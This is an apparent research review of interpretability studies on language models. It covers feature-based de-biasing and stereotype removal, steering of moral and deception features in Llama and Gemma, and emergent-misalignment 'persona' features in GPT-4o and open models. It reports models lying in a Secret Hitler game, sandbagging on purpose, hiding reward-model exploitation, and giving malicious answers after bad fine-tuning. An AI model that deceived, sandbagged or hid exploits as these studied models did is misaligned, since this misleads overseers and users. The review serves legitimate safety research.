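*Bias in Bios*, the source of the biographies, may be too easy a test to show that dictionaries are useful. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, an Alignment Forum post about Marks and colleagues' method, reports a much simpler fix for Pythia 70M. Deleting pronouns and titles such as "Mr" from the training biographies, then training a classifier on layer 1, gave 93.7% accuracy overall and 89.2% in the worst group. The full SHIFT method with retraining had reached 93.1% and 89.0% on the same model.

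The post also shows that much of the original repair came from features for individual words. Of the 55 features that Marks and colleagues removed from Pythia, ten belonged to the dictionary for the embedding, the vector a token has before the first layer processes it and before the model has used any context. Removing only those ten gave an accuracy of 85.6%, compared with 88.5% for removing all 55.

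These tests used only Pythia, but the post argues that the criticism also applies to Gemma because the biographies are the same. That seems right for the result about deleting words, since deleting them should help with any model. The result about embeddings doesn't apply directly, because Gemma Scope has no dictionary for Gemma's embeddings and all 46 features in the Gemma experiment came from later points in the model. Those features may still have been features for "she" and "her", as features in early layers often are.

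The dictionary still has one advantage over deleting gendered words. Deleting them requires already knowing that gender is the problem, whereas a person could learn this by reading the 46 features. In this case, reading a few of the biographies would also have revealed it. A harder test would use a bias that no list of words captures, and the post suggests separating what is correct from what merely pleases the user.

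### Stereotypes about jobs in Gemma's chat model

Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, asked whether one can remove a stereotype from a model without impairing its ability to recognise the group. They gave the Gemma 2 9B chat model lists of eight names or professions and told it to assign a gender or race to each. Names have a more or less correct answer, and the model got 87.3% of genders and 94.9% of races right. For professions such as nurse or engineer, any consistent answer is a stereotype.

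They measured the stereotype by how far the model's answers were from an even split:

KL = Σ P(c) ln( P(c) / R(c) )

P(c) is the share of the model's answers in category c, and R(c) is the share in an even split. KL is 0 when the answers are evenly split. If 90% of the answers describe nurses as female, KL is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37.

Shan and Mueller ranked Gemma Scope features by their estimated effect on the model's answer and, separately, by how closely their activation strength correlated with a particular group. They removed the top 100 features per layer and repeated the task. The table shows some of the results, and its bias column gives the change in KL divergence for professions.

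| Features removed | Bias | Accuracy on names |
|---|---|---|
| Largest effect when assigning gender to names | −6.1% | +0.8% |
| Largest effect when assigning race to names | −34.2% | −2.1% |
| Most correlated with race, from professions | Little change | −14.5% |
| On both lists for race | Up to +95% or more | About the same |

The paper concludes that stereotypes and recognition depend on separate mechanisms. The second row supports this best, because racial bias fell by a third while the model still recognised nearly all the names. The 6.1% gender result is less impressive than it looks, because it seems to come from a few jobs such as cook, CEO and supervisor, while the answers for almost every other profession stayed exactly the same. Racial bias also changed unevenly, falling sharply for engineers and rising slightly for janitors and carpenters.

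The results were reversed on a third task, matching professions with levels of education. Removing the features with the largest effect increased the bias by 75.5%, because the model began to answer "bachelor's degree" for nearly everything. Removing the correlated features reduced the bias by 30.7%.

Shan and Mueller found that the 100 features with the largest effects respond to formal phrasing, technical terms and academic language rather than to social groups, so it is hard to call any of them "bias features". They suggest that the model uses formal language as a proxy for competence and associates competence with certain groups. That could be true, but removing 100 features per layer is a large change, and features for formal text might affect how the model handles any list of instructions. Bias rose or fell sharply depending on which set was removed, which could also happen if the removals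 were just disrupting the answers. Removing the same number of random features, as Marks and colleagues did, would help distinguish these explanations.

### Information about groups and the concept of unfairness

A feature for "she" carries information about gender, and whether it is unfair to use that information depends on the task. A translator working on a nurse's biography in French needs it, because French has different words for male and female nurses, but a recruiter shortlisting nurses for a job should ignore it. The feature is the same in both cases, so examining it alone does not show whether a particular use is unfair.

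In the profession experiment, the person reading the features judged that gender was irrelevant. In Shan and Mueller's experiment, that judgement came from the choice of an even split as the standard. Neither experiment required the model to represent the judgement, so both could have succeeded fully on a model with no concept of fairness.

A feature for unfairness as a wrong, by contrast, should be active on "they rejected her because she was a woman", but also on "he got the contract because his uncle runs the council", where no social group is involved. It should be inactive on "she works as a nurse". It should also distinguish a firm that pays two people differently for the same work from one that pays them differently because one of them works twice the hours, even though the two descriptions share most of their words.

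None of these studies looked for such a feature. Yu and colleagues came closer with their fairness vignettes, but the evidence-grading feature they found is clearly not such a feature. The fairness features on Neuronpedia are better candidates, and testing them on pairs of sentences like those above would show whether they track which treatment is unfair or only the topic. For hostility towards groups, the nearest candidate is Minder and colleagues' chat-only feature for stereotypes, which was active on a remark about disliking French people. It might represent prejudice as something objectionable, or just generalisations about nationalities. A quick first check would be whether it is also active on "I love French people".

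## Moral-choice and deception features in Llama 70B and Gemma 2

Three groups of outside researchers tested whether changing the strength of features labeled as related to morality or deception changes how moral or honest a model is. Using Goodfire's features for Llama 70B models, they chose features mainly by their labels, turned them up and down, and recorded how the model answered moral dilemmas, whether it lied in a game, and whether it said it was conscious. One of the groups also examined Gemma 2.

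### Goodfire's map and interface

All three groups used Ember, an online service that Goodfire launched in December 2024. It let users search for features and steer with them without a computer that could run a 70B model.

The same month, McGrath, Balsam and colleagues (2024) published *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B*, which includes an interactive map that places similar features close together. One cluster has labels for finely distinguished types of behaviour, such as "tactical deception" and "acts of deception", but they had not yet verified that these features have distinct effects.

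Some relevant features may also have been missing. McGrath and colleagues removed about 3.5% of the features from the 70B dictionary and 30% from the Llama 3.1 8B dictionary, though these figures include features that were never active. They say most of the harmful features they removed concerned graphic descriptions of crime. In *Our Approach to Safety*, Goodfire also lists "malicious behaviors" among the things it filtered out, which could include some kinds of deception.

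In one demonstration, they asked Llama about the Andromeda Galaxy while turning up a feature for talking like a pirate. At a strength of 0.5 the style changed completely. At 0.6 most facts were still correct, at 1 many were wrong, and at 1.4 all were wrong. Pirate talk has no special connection with honesty, so a loss of accuracy under steering in the experiments below doesn't show that a feature concerns truthfulness.

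### Steering answers to moral dilemmas

In early 2025, researchers steered the 70B versions of Llama 3.1 and 3.3 while the models answered two questionnaires: the nine-statement Oxford Utilitarianism Scale and the Greatest Good Benchmark, an expanded version for language models. Both measure two attitudes separately. Instrumental harm is the view that a greater good can justify harming some people, and impartial beneficence is the view that everyone's welfare counts equally, including that of strangers. Answers range from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), and the researchers averaged them, weighting each answer by the model's probability of giving it. Without steering, the Llama models scored between 2 and 3 on instrumental harm, while people typically score around 4.

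The researchers chose the top ten features Ember returned for the word "moral". For a larger test on Llama 3.3, they took the top ten for each of six terms ("moral", "altruism", "greater good", "ethic", "integrity" and "dignity") and removed one duplicate, which left 59 features. They steered with strengths from −0.5 to 0.5 because stronger settings produced nonsense or answers that weren't a single token.

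Llama 3.1 was easier to steer than Llama 3.3, and fewer of the ten features shifted its answers on instrumental harm than on impartial beneficence. In Llama 3.3, the 59 features had little effect on most questions about instrumental harm and a larger effect on those about impartial beneficence. The researchers plotted these changes for each question but did not report an average for either attitude.

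They suggest that safety training has given Llama 3.3 a firm aversion to causing harm. But they also found that it was more confident in its answers than Llama 3.1, and confidence alone makes a score harder to move. For example, suppose steering multiplies the odds of answering 3 rather than 2 by about 2.7. If the model was evenly split between the two answers, the probability of a 3 rises from 50% to 73%, and the score from 2.50 to 2.73. If the model gave 99% to the answer 2, the probability of a 3 rises from 1% to 2.7%, and the score only from 2.01 to about 2.03, a change about 14 times smaller. Safety training may well be the source of the confidence, but the features could still play a part in how the model judges harm even if steering them barely changes its answer.

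Llama 3.3 sometimes corrects itself when steered, but this can't explain the questionnaire results, because a model that answers with a single token has no opportunity to do so. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered the model towards irrelevant topics and found that in 3.8% of its responses it interrupted itself, started again and gave a better answer. The four smaller models they tested did this less than 1% of the time.

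The wording of the questions strongly affected Llama 3.3's scores. One item says that it is permissible to manipulate and publicly humiliate someone if this prevents them from harming countless innocents. The researchers wrote a reversed version, which says that it is morally necessary to risk the harm rather than humiliate the person. Anyone who rejects the first statement should accept the second. But on most questions, reversing the wording moved Llama 3.3 from a low score on instrumental harm to a high one, as would happen if it tended to disagree with both statements. The reversed wording also made the model easier to steer. At least part of its apparent aversion to harm may therefore be a tendency to disagree with strongly worded moral claims.

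The comparison between Llama 3.1 and 3.3 has the same problem as Yu and colleagues' comparison of base and chat models, since the dictionary presumably changed along with the model. The researchers also don't report steering with non-moral features, so it's unclear whether the moral content of the 59 features mattered. They report that the labels were a poor guide to the effects. Of two features with similar labels about fairness, one could move the answers a lot and the other hardly at all.

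### Lying about a secret role

DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *The Secret Agenda*, tested deception features on a model that was actually lying. They adapted the party game *Secret Hitler*, in which a small team tries to get its secret leader elected. The model receives an invented transcript of five rounds and joins in the sixth as the Fascist Leader. Two other players demand to know its party. The rules forbid lying, but nobody enforces them, and the next president can pardon a liar. The model is prompted to play ruthlessly to win, and it will probably lose if it tells the truth.

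All 38 models tested lied at least once. The exact lying rates are uncertain because each model had between 2 and 30 runs, but they were between 90% and 100% for a group of mid-sized models that included Llama 3.3 70B.

For Gemma 2, DeLeeuw and colleagues searched a 16K Gemma Scope dictionary for words such as "deception" and "manipulation", then checked whether the resulting features were active in transcripts where the model lied.

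| Gemma feature | Label | During the lies |
|---|---|---|
| 14,971 | Deception and betrayal | Mostly inactive |
| 1,741 | Falsehoods in political speech | Mostly inactive |
| 6,442 | Deception and manipulation | Mostly inactive |
| 10,248 | Misinformation in news contexts | Mostly inactive |
| 5,665 | Secrecy in interactions | Reliably active |

The first four were also inactive on selected examples from an earlier experiment, in which a stock-trading agent hid its insider trading from its managers. The secrecy feature may simply respond to the game's subject of secret roles. Ruling this out would require checking whether the feature is just as active when the model has an honest role.

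The game's rules mention deception several times, which also allows a simple check that the features were working. A feature for deception as a topic should be active on those words even if it is inactive when the model outputs "I am a Liberal". The paper doesn't report whether any of the features was active on them. It also gives feature numbers without a layer and mentions a "Gemma 2 8B", a size that doesn't exist. According to an appendix, the tests used the chat version of the dictionary, which would leave the 16K dictionaries at layers 9, 20 and 31 of the 9B model as the candidates.

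For Llama 3.3 70B, the researchers steered with more than 100 hand-picked features related to deception, dishonesty, identity, scheming and similar subjects. To avoid political associations, they renamed the parties Snails and Slugs and made the model the leader of the Slugs. The model kept claiming to be a Snail whether the feature "tactical deception and misdirection methods" was set to −1, the lowest setting, or +1, the highest. By contrast, turning down a feature for bananas did stop the model from mentioning bananas.

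An appendix lists three exceptions, presumably from the same tests:

- Turning three features all the way down together occasionally prevented the lie, but the text became much less coherent.
- Turning up a feature for "articles and linking words in formal declarations" produced guilty confessions that resembled public apologies.
- Turning up "people falling for deception or trickery" could make the model lie in response to prompts where it normally didn't.

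The second of these features has a label about grammar, so a search for deception would never have found it.

The paper doesn't report how many times the researchers ran the game with each feature, and it acknowledges that its samples are small. If a feature reduced the lying rate from 95% to 70%, a test of three runs would still produce three lies about a third of the time. Turning features up could also show little, since the model already lied almost every time.

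DeLeeuw and colleagues had more success when they ignored the labels. They ran 149 insider-trading prompts on Llama, sorted the responses by whether the model made the trade or refused, and found clearly different patterns of active features in the two groups. They take this as a sign that the dictionary captures ethical decision-making. But the top features in the 8B dictionary have labels such as "quantity fields in structured data" and "trade execution code patterns". These features could simply reflect the writing of a trade order, and they would probably be just as active on a legal trade.

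### Claims of experience and false answers

*Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt, 2025) found large effects from some of the same kinds of features. The paper is about why models claim to be conscious, but its experiment on Llama 3.3 70B is also evidence about what deception features do.

They used six features related to deception or role-play. One was labeled "tactical deception and misdirection methods", as was the feature that had no effect on lying in the game. Others concerned acts of dishonesty, keeping up a cover story, playing a character, and instructions to hide being artificial. The model first followed a prompt to focus on its own focusing, then answered whether it was "subjectively conscious in this moment". Turning down any one of the six features made the model say yes nearly every time, and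 turning it up made the model mostly say no.

In a second test, Berg and colleagues adjusted two to four of the features at once, at strengths of 0.4 to 0.6 in either direction. The model said it was conscious in 96% of 50 runs with the features turned down and in 16% with them turned up. After three other opening prompts, including one about the Roman Empire, it never claimed experience in either condition.

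Nobody knows the correct answer to the question about consciousness, so this result can't show whether the features make the model more or less honest. Berg and colleagues repeated the steering on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. A language model judged 44% of the answers truthful with the features turned down and 20% with them turned up. The share was higher with the features turned down in 28 of the 29 categories they could compare. Berg and colleagues suggest that the features may represent honesty in general.

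The paper gives no TruthfulQA score without steering. If Llama normally scores 30% under the same conditions, turning the features down made it more truthful, but if it normally scores 60%, both settings made it worse, to different degrees. The paper also doesn't compare these features with unrelated ones, which the pirate demonstration suggests could reduce accuracy too. If four features have directions at right angles and each is set to 0.5, the combined push has a length of √4 × 0.5 = 1, the strength at which pirate talk came with many false facts. General damage would not obviously depend on the sign of the push, so the consistent difference between the two settings suggests that these directions matter. But the model might give wrong answers without lying, because it has started playing a character or because steering has disrupted its recall.

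Another experiment with the same dictionary shows why a comparison with unrelated features is important. *Can SAE Steering Reveal Sandbagging* told Llama 3.3 70B to do badly on purpose on 1,000 questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, which cut its accuracy from 58.6% to 15.6%. The researchers then steered it with 15 features, including one labelled "Intentional misrepresentation of true capability or value for strategic advantage". They measured how much of the lost accuracy came back:

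recovery = (steered accuracy − 15.6%) / (58.6% − 15.6%)

For example, a steered accuracy of 37.1% would be a recovery of one half. Some features related to testing or underperforming did better than unrelated ones. But a feature about emphasising accuracy and truthfulness had no significant effect, while one for Japanese emoticons helped when turned up. The researchers call the results ambiguous and suggest that steering may just be adding noise, which is known to restore some hidden ability.

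Berg and colleagues checked whether their features simply weaken safety training. They steered on prompts for violent, toxic, sexual, political and self-harm content and scored the responses from 1 to 5. They report no systematic effect, and most scores stayed near 1. But the toxicity score was 1.00 with the features turned down and 2.05 with them turned up, and the political bias score was 1.35 with them turned down and 1.90 with them turned up. With 20 runs per category, this is weak evidence, but it suggests that turning these features up may change more than the model's honesty.

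### Why the two deception experiments disagree

Steering strength probably doesn't explain why the tactical deception feature changed claims of experience but not lying. DeLeeuw and colleagues used the more extreme settings, and in the consciousness test each feature had an effect when steered alone.

The tasks may explain why the two results differ, for the same reason that a confident model is hard to move on a questionnaire. The change from 96% to 16% is a change in log-odds from ln(0.96/0.04) = 3.2 to ln(0.16/0.84) = −1.7, a range of about 4.8, or 2.4 in each direction if the effect is symmetrical. Suppose that Llama has a 99.9% chance of lying in the game, because it is prompted to win and lying is the obvious way to do so. Its log-odds of lying are then 6.9, and a push of 2.4 towards honesty reduces them to 4.5, which is still a 98.9% chance of lying. A few runs would not reveal such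 a small change. If the normal chance were 90%, the same push would reduce it to about 45%, which would be hard to miss. The two results are therefore compatible if Llama was almost certain to lie without steering, and measuring its unsteered rate of lying precisely would help settle whether it was.

The features may also represent something other than lying. The table compares three possibilities with what the researchers observed.

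| The features represent | During a lie in the game | Turned down in the game | Turned up on TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception as a topic | Inactive unless the speech mentions deceit | Lies continue, perhaps in other words | More talk of tricks, more errors |
| Role-play | Active throughout | The model drops its part | Answers in character, more errors |
| The act of lying | Active on the false statement | Fewer lies | More false answers |
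| Observed | Four of five Gemma features mostly inactive | Llama kept lying, sometimes with a different lie | 20% truthful, compared with 44% when turned down |

The game results best fit the view that these features respond to the topic of deception rather than to the act of deceiving. A speech that says "I am a Snail" is a lie, but it doesn't mention lying. A labelling model that reads passages about fraud or betrayal would give a topic feature these labels. However, the evidence comes from two models. The paper's conclusion says that deception features were seldom active in Llama either, but it gives specific results only for Gemma.

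The topic of deception could also explain some of the answers about consciousness. With the features turned up, Llama's denials were full of the vocabulary of deception. It called itself "a machine designed to maintain the illusion of awareness" and described its words as a fabrication. Yu and colleagues' Care vector behaved similarly, since it came from descriptions of cruelty and made the model endorse compassion.

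Berg and colleagues argue that role-play doesn't explain the model's claims of experience. If the model were playing a conscious character, turning up the role-play features should produce more claims, but it produced fewer. They assume that turning up a role-play feature makes the model play roles. Turning up a feature for instructions to hide being artificial might instead bring up the fact that the model is artificial, and so lead it to deny having experience. The six features also may not all represent the same thing, and the pooled test can't separate them.

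The Gemma features were mostly inactive in the insider-trading examples too. This counts against the argument that a real lying feature would be inactive in a game because lying there is only acting, although the insider-trading scenario is also a simulation.

Dictionaries seem to contain information about lying outside the labelled features. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) trained probes to detect several kinds of lie in Gemma 2 27B and found that dictionary features worked about as well as the original activations, or slightly worse. The main exception was the paper's "harm-pressure" setting, where the features improved some probes and seemed to help separate deception from overlapping safety signals. A probe can combine many features whatever their labels, so this result is consistent with the failure of individual deception features.

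Researchers can also find features for dishonest behaviour by comparing feature activity on honest and dishonest responses. *43 SAE Features Differentiate Concealment from Confession* examined versions of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in a reward model and hide that they were doing so. It found 43 features that were consistently more active when the model concealed this than when it confessed. The follow-up, *When Are Concealment Features Learned*, used the same 3,573 pairs of responses and reported that one of these features is active on appreciative replies that deflect the question and another on stock descriptions of the model itself. A person searching the labels for "deception" would probably have missed both. However, these features may represent a polite style that this particular model used for evasion.

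The lying game would allow a cleaner comparison. A model assigned the role of Snail and a model assigned the role of Slug can both say "I am a Snail", but only the second is lying. Because the words are identical, a feature that is consistently more active on the false statement can't be responding to the wording. It might still respond to the assigned role, which one could check by having a Slug admit to being a Slug.

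### What can still be rerun

Ember no longer exists in its original form, so none of the three experiments can be repeated exactly as the researchers ran them. In February 2026, Goodfire added a notice to *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering* saying that Ember's demo interface and API have been deprecated.

Goodfire's release of the dictionary for Llama 3.3 70B consists of a 4.3 GB file of weights and a small configuration file. It does not include the labels, which the company offered through Ember. Users can still search the dictionary by text on Neuronpedia's *Goodfire · Llama 3.3 70B Instruct SAE* page, and the site has supported steering with its features since November 2025.

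The main obstacle is finding the same features again. Both deception papers identify their Llama features by label rather than number, and Neuronpedia shows new labels written by other models. Its label for feature 45,033 is "Burberry, Gebiss, ebikes, arbres", which mixes a brand and a product with the German for "teeth" and the French for "trees". Without an old copy of Goodfire's labels, a researcher would have to search for features that are active on passages about tactical deception, and might still not find the right one.

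Readers can only partly repeat the questionnaire experiment, because Goodfire released dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B but not for Llama 3.1 70B. The Gemma part of the lying game is easier to repeat, because those dictionaries are all public and readers can look up each feature number at the three likely layers. For Llama, the game's transcript is too long for Neuronpedia's batch requests, which allow 256 tokens per prompt, so a full run probably needs a computer that can hold the 70B model.

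Anyone with such a computer can also choose which layer to steer. Goodfire trained the dictionary on layer 50 of 80, but McKenzie and colleagues got better results by adding the same decoder directions at layer 33. They also found that setting 26 features associated with self-correction to zero made the model restart its answers 25% less often, while zeroing random features didn't reduce restarts. The deception experiments lack this comparison with random features. McKenzie and colleagues avoided naming the 26 features after a function because they consider Goodfire's automatic labels unreliable for many features.

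## Misaligned persona features in GPT-4o and in open models

Features chosen by their labels did little to stop Llama from lying in the party game. Another way to look for harm features is to make a model behave worse through training and see which features change. OpenAI did this with GPT-4o, and two other groups did it with open models. This is one of the few cases where outsiders can compare a feature reported in a closed model with features they can inspect themselves.

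### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Jan Betley and others fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests whose answers contained security holes. The model learned to write insecure code, but about a fifth of its answers to questions unrelated to programming were also malicious. Researchers use the term "emergent misalignment" for this spread from a narrow fault to general bad behaviour.

Training on bad advice has the same effect. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) describes a version of GPT-4o trained on wrong answers about car maintenance. When a user asked it for ten ways to make money quickly, its list began with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. The original model suggested freelance work and selling valuables.

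### The toxic persona feature in GPT-4o

The full study is *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* by Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) (not the Wang group that built SAILS). They trained eight copies of GPT-4o on wrong answers, each in a different subject, including health, law and mathematics, and a ninth copy on insecure code. All nine became broadly misaligned, while copies trained on correct answers did not.

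Their dictionary has 2.1 million features and covers the middle layer of GPT-4o. They trained it on the base model with pretraining text only, then applied it to the chat model before and after the bad training. For each feature i they computed

Δᵢ = mean strength after training − mean strength before training

over 44 prompts that tend to bring out bad behaviour, such as asking what the model would do as ruler of the world. They averaged Δ over the nine misaligned models and numbered the features by rank, so #10 is the feature with the tenth largest increase.

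They then steered the original GPT-4o with each of the top 1,000 features at the same strength and kept the 40 that produced the most misaligned answers. For each of these, they looked for the highest strength at which no more than 10% of answers were incoherent. At those strengths, ten features stood out, and feature #10 had the largest effect.

Wang and colleagues call #10 the "toxic persona" feature. In web text, it activates most on speech by morally questionable characters, including German airmen overheard joking about firing on crowds. The individual words with the highest activations often have no obvious link to cruelty, so the feature seems to represent the kind of person speaking throughout a passage. In chats, it activates on jailbreaks that tell the model to play a character without rules. Its peak activation separates these jailbreaks from ordinary instructions with an AUROC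 of 0.96 and from other kinds of jailbreak with an AUROC of 0.93.

Turning up feature #10 made the original GPT-4o's answers sound like a comic-book villain's. Its answer to a prompt offering one wish was a request for unlimited control over everyone's lives. According to OpenAI, turning the feature down in the misaligned models reduced their bad behaviour, almost completely in the model trained on insecure code but less in the one trained on bad legal advice. This reverse test strengthens the result because Wang and colleagues had narrowed the list of features by their effects on the original model.

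Six of the other nine features concern sarcasm or something close to it, such as scathing reviews and descriptions of what not to do. Turning up one of these, #10, produced more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, whereas turning up another, for satire, did produce factual errors. Compared with models trained on subtly wrong advice, models trained on obviously wrong advice had more activity in a feature for sarcasm in fiction and gave more absurd answers.

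The toxic persona feature (#10) could also serve as an early warning of misalignment. When only 5% of the training examples were bad, it was already clearly more active, although the model's misalignment score was still zero.

### Features for the helpful assistant

Bad training also makes some features less active. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examined the 1,000 features whose activity had fallen most in the same dictionary. Many of the ten features that best restored good behaviour concern giving advice or answering questions.

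Turning up the feature with the largest fall, #−1, worked best, bringing both misaligned and incoherent answers below 1% in all the misaligned models. In web text, the feature responds to explanatory consumer advice, and in chats it is most active on the marker that opens each of the assistant's messages. OpenAI calls it the "assistant persona" feature.

Turning the assistant features down in the original model produced little misalignment, whereas turning the misaligned-persona features up produced misalignment and turning them down reduced it. OpenAI concludes that the misaligned-persona features drive misalignment and that the assistant features protect against it. But the result doesn't show that losing #−1 helps cause misalignment. GPT-5 described the answers with #−1 turned up as clear, neutral and practical, and those with it turned down as whimsical. Turning up a feature for sensible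 advice might correct almost any strange answer, whatever the cause.

### The same search in Llama and Qwen

In May 2025, Andy Arditi and Runjin Chen used Arditi's dictionaries, described earlier, to look for such features in the chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They published their results that September as *Finding "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models*.

Arditi and Chen made each model misaligned by training it on bad medical advice. They then ran medical questions through both versions and computed δ, the difference-in-means vector from the original to the misaligned model, at the last token before the reply. Like Yu and colleagues, they ranked features by how closely their decoder directions matched this vector, keeping the top 200 per layer. Claude labelled these features and rated their relevance to misalignment. Arditi and Chen also steered with each feature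 on 32 two-choice questions, such as whether to return a lost wallet. The features with the largest effects clustered around layers 7 to 11 in Llama and 11 to 15 in Qwen, so they reviewed the top 200 features at layers 11 and 15 and chose ten from each.

| Model | Feature | Most active on | Effect of turning it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 87,027 | Jailbreaks that ask for an evil character | Wishes for a nuclear disaster; invites Hitler and Pol Pot to dinner |
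| Llama | 16,205 | Gaslighting and coercive relationships | As ruler, would isolate and punish the disobedient |
| Llama | 33,274 | "AntiGPT" jailbreaks; opposites in general | Not described |
| Llama | 127,533 | The quotation mark before a discriminatory remark | Not described |
| Llama | 110,281 | Requests for nonsense | Advises folding a paper clip 17 times to get rich |
| Qwen | 129,593 | Cruelty and torture | Says it enjoys making people suffer |

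Both the Qwen feature and Yu and colleagues' Care vector could be called cruelty directions, but only the Qwen feature made a model speak as a cruel person. The list also includes a nonsense feature, so it isn't purely about morality.

The ten Llama features have cosine similarities with δ between 0.079 and 0.134. By the earlier estimate, the highest value expected from chance alone is about 0.07, so the lowest of the ten are barely above chance. If the ten directions were at right angles to each other, together they would account for about 11% of the squared length of δ, so most of what the training changed lies in other directions.

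Setting the ten features to zero still reduced each model's misaligned answers considerably but did not eliminate them, and the models remained coherent. A comparison with ten other features from the top 200 would have made this more convincing. After a reader asked about chance variation, Arditi and Chen trained each model with three random seeds. All ten Llama features were in the top 200 with every seed, but only five of the ten Qwen features were.

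They were surprised that many of these features also grew when they trained the models on good medical advice, though usually by less. They suggest, with very low confidence, that chat training suppresses such features and that any further training partly undoes this.

### How independent the two studies were

Arditi and Chen worked without knowing of OpenAI's study and stopped when they learned of it, so their discovery of these features is independent evidence. Both groups used sparse autoencoders to follow up Betley's result, but they made different choices at almost every step. OpenAI's dictionary has 16 times as many features, was trained on more than 200 times as many tokens, and came from a base model rather than a chat model. OpenAI also ranked features by their average strength over whole prompts, not by their direction at one token.

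Their account of the results is less independent. They had read OpenAI's paper before publishing, and it may have influenced their use of the term "misaligned persona" and their choice of which ten features to present. Although the work was independent of OpenAI, it was not independent of the large AI companies, because they did it in Anthropic's fellowship programme with Anthropic's Jack Lindsey as their mentor.

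The training data for Arditi's dictionaries also included a little insecure code and bad medical advice, which could have created features specifically for misalignment. To test this, Arditi and Chen trained three more dictionaries at layer 11 of Llama. One trained without any misaligned examples still worked well for finding misalignment features, so the result doesn't depend on those examples. But a dictionary trained only on web-type text yielded substantially fewer. OpenAI found its features with a dictionary trained only on pretraining text, perhaps because that dictionary was much larger.

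### Four open models before and after misaligned training

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues at the University of Bonn ran the largest test on open models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026). They used Arditi's dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, and Google DeepMind's for the chat versions of Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

They trained one copy of each model on subtly harmful answers about medicine, law or security and another on good answers about the same subject. They then subtracted the second copy's mean feature strengths from the first's. The subtraction removes changes that any training on medical questions would cause, including the growth that had puzzled Arditi and Chen. Training on the harmful answers produced misalignment rates of 17% to 35%, compared with at most 0.4% for the good answers.

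Most of the 200 features that grew the most, and of the 200 that shrank the most, had no obvious connection to morality. But in all four models, features for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play grew. Features for refusal, responding to a crisis, empathetic language and the model's identity as an assistant shrank, in line with OpenAI's later finding.

Vetter and colleagues then chose 126 features, mainly by their labels, and steered the well-behaved copies with each one. Twenty-five of these features made them misaligned while no more than 10% of the models' answers were incoherent.

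| Model | Features that worked | Strongest feature | Rate with steering | Highest rate from training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 9 of 29 | 16,410, harmful jailbreak persona | 62.1% | 35.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 7 of 39 | 101,487, prescriptive gender morality | 35.0% | 27.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 of 33 | 130,649, propagandistic praise | 24.6% | 27.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 5 of 25 | 123,426, Machiavellian strategist | 16.3% | 26.7% |

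The last column uses the paper's results by subject. The paper's summary table gives lower maximums for Llama and Qwen, which makes steering look stronger than training for Llama, when it was slightly weaker.

Feature 16,410 is the closest open counterpart to OpenAI's toxic persona. It activates on attempts to make the assistant "uncensored" or evil, and the tokens it promotes include "immoral", "sinister" and "sadistic". When the feature was turned up, Gemma called itself a harmful assistant and proposed cruel plans, sometimes adding that they were only hypothetical.

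As a control, Vetter and colleagues also steered every model except Gemma 3 with 50 random features from the same top 200. The random features produced average misalignment rates of 0.06% to 0.20%, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for the chosen features. The labels therefore helped identify effective features, even though four out of five chosen features didn't work. A feature's rank by growth did not predict its effect.

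Three of the four Llama features that worked (87,027, 16,205 and 130,649) are among Arditi and Chen's ten. This confirms that those features have the effect, but it doesn't show that a new dictionary would contain them, because both groups used the same dictionary and Vetter and colleagues had read the earlier list.

Steering could also repair the misaligned copies. Turning up a Llama feature for claims about being an assistant reduced misalignment in the medically trained Llama copy from 22.9% to 1.7%. Other features worked much better in one direction than in the other. Turning up a Gemma 3 feature for science-fiction accounts of AI produced only 4.4% misalignment, but turning it down in the medically trained Gemma 3 copy reduced misalignment from 35.0% to 4.2%. The gender morality feature was the most effective one for making Gemma 2 misaligned but worked poorly for repairing it.

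### Web pages that activate the features

If these features exist before the misaligned training, the models presumably learned them from ordinary text. Vetter and colleagues ran a million web pages through the models and ranked the pages by how strongly they activated each of 23 effective features. The top pages included descriptions of villains from fan sites, stories of domination, and first-person accounts of abuse. For sarcasm features, the top pages covered many subjects but shared a mocking tone. The pages came from an open collection because none of the companies has published its training text. The rankings show what activates a feature now, but only suggest how the model learned it.

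They also tested whether such text could make a model misaligned. For one feature in each of three models, they selected 1,000 pages that strongly activated it, had a language model write a question for each page to answer, and removed web clutter while keeping as much of the original wording as possible. Training on the resulting data did not cause clear misalignment. The highest misalignment rate was 4.6%, in Gemma 3, where 32% of answers were incoherent.

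When GPT-4o mini instead wrote new questions and answers based on the same pages, misalignment in Gemma 3 rose to 10.4%, with under 10% incoherent, compared with 4.0% for answers based on random pages. Vetter and colleagues conclude that the content of the pages contributes more than the format and machine-written style. That is true of Gemma 3, but for Gemma 2 the rates at the same training setting were 6.3% and 3.8%, so answers based on random pages produced more than half of the effect.

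Wang and colleagues also had little success inducing misalignment with human-written text. They trained GPT-4o on data that included vulnerable code from real projects and wrong answers to mathematics problems. Misalignment appeared only alongside incoherence, and the toxic persona feature activated fairly weakly.

These results leave open whether human writing can cause emergent misalignment. The web pages were poor replies to questions, and the human answers in OpenAI's test were mostly mistaken or unsuitable rather than malicious. Neither group tried the most promising material, harmful advice that people deliberately gave to others.

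When Vetter and colleagues trained models on each feature's top 1,000 web pages in raw form, 21 of the 23 features became more active, but this didn't produce clean misalignment either. A feature can therefore become more active without making the model behave badly in general, perhaps because the increase is too small or because the model doesn't connect the villain in the text with its own role as the assistant.

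### Evidence against a single persona

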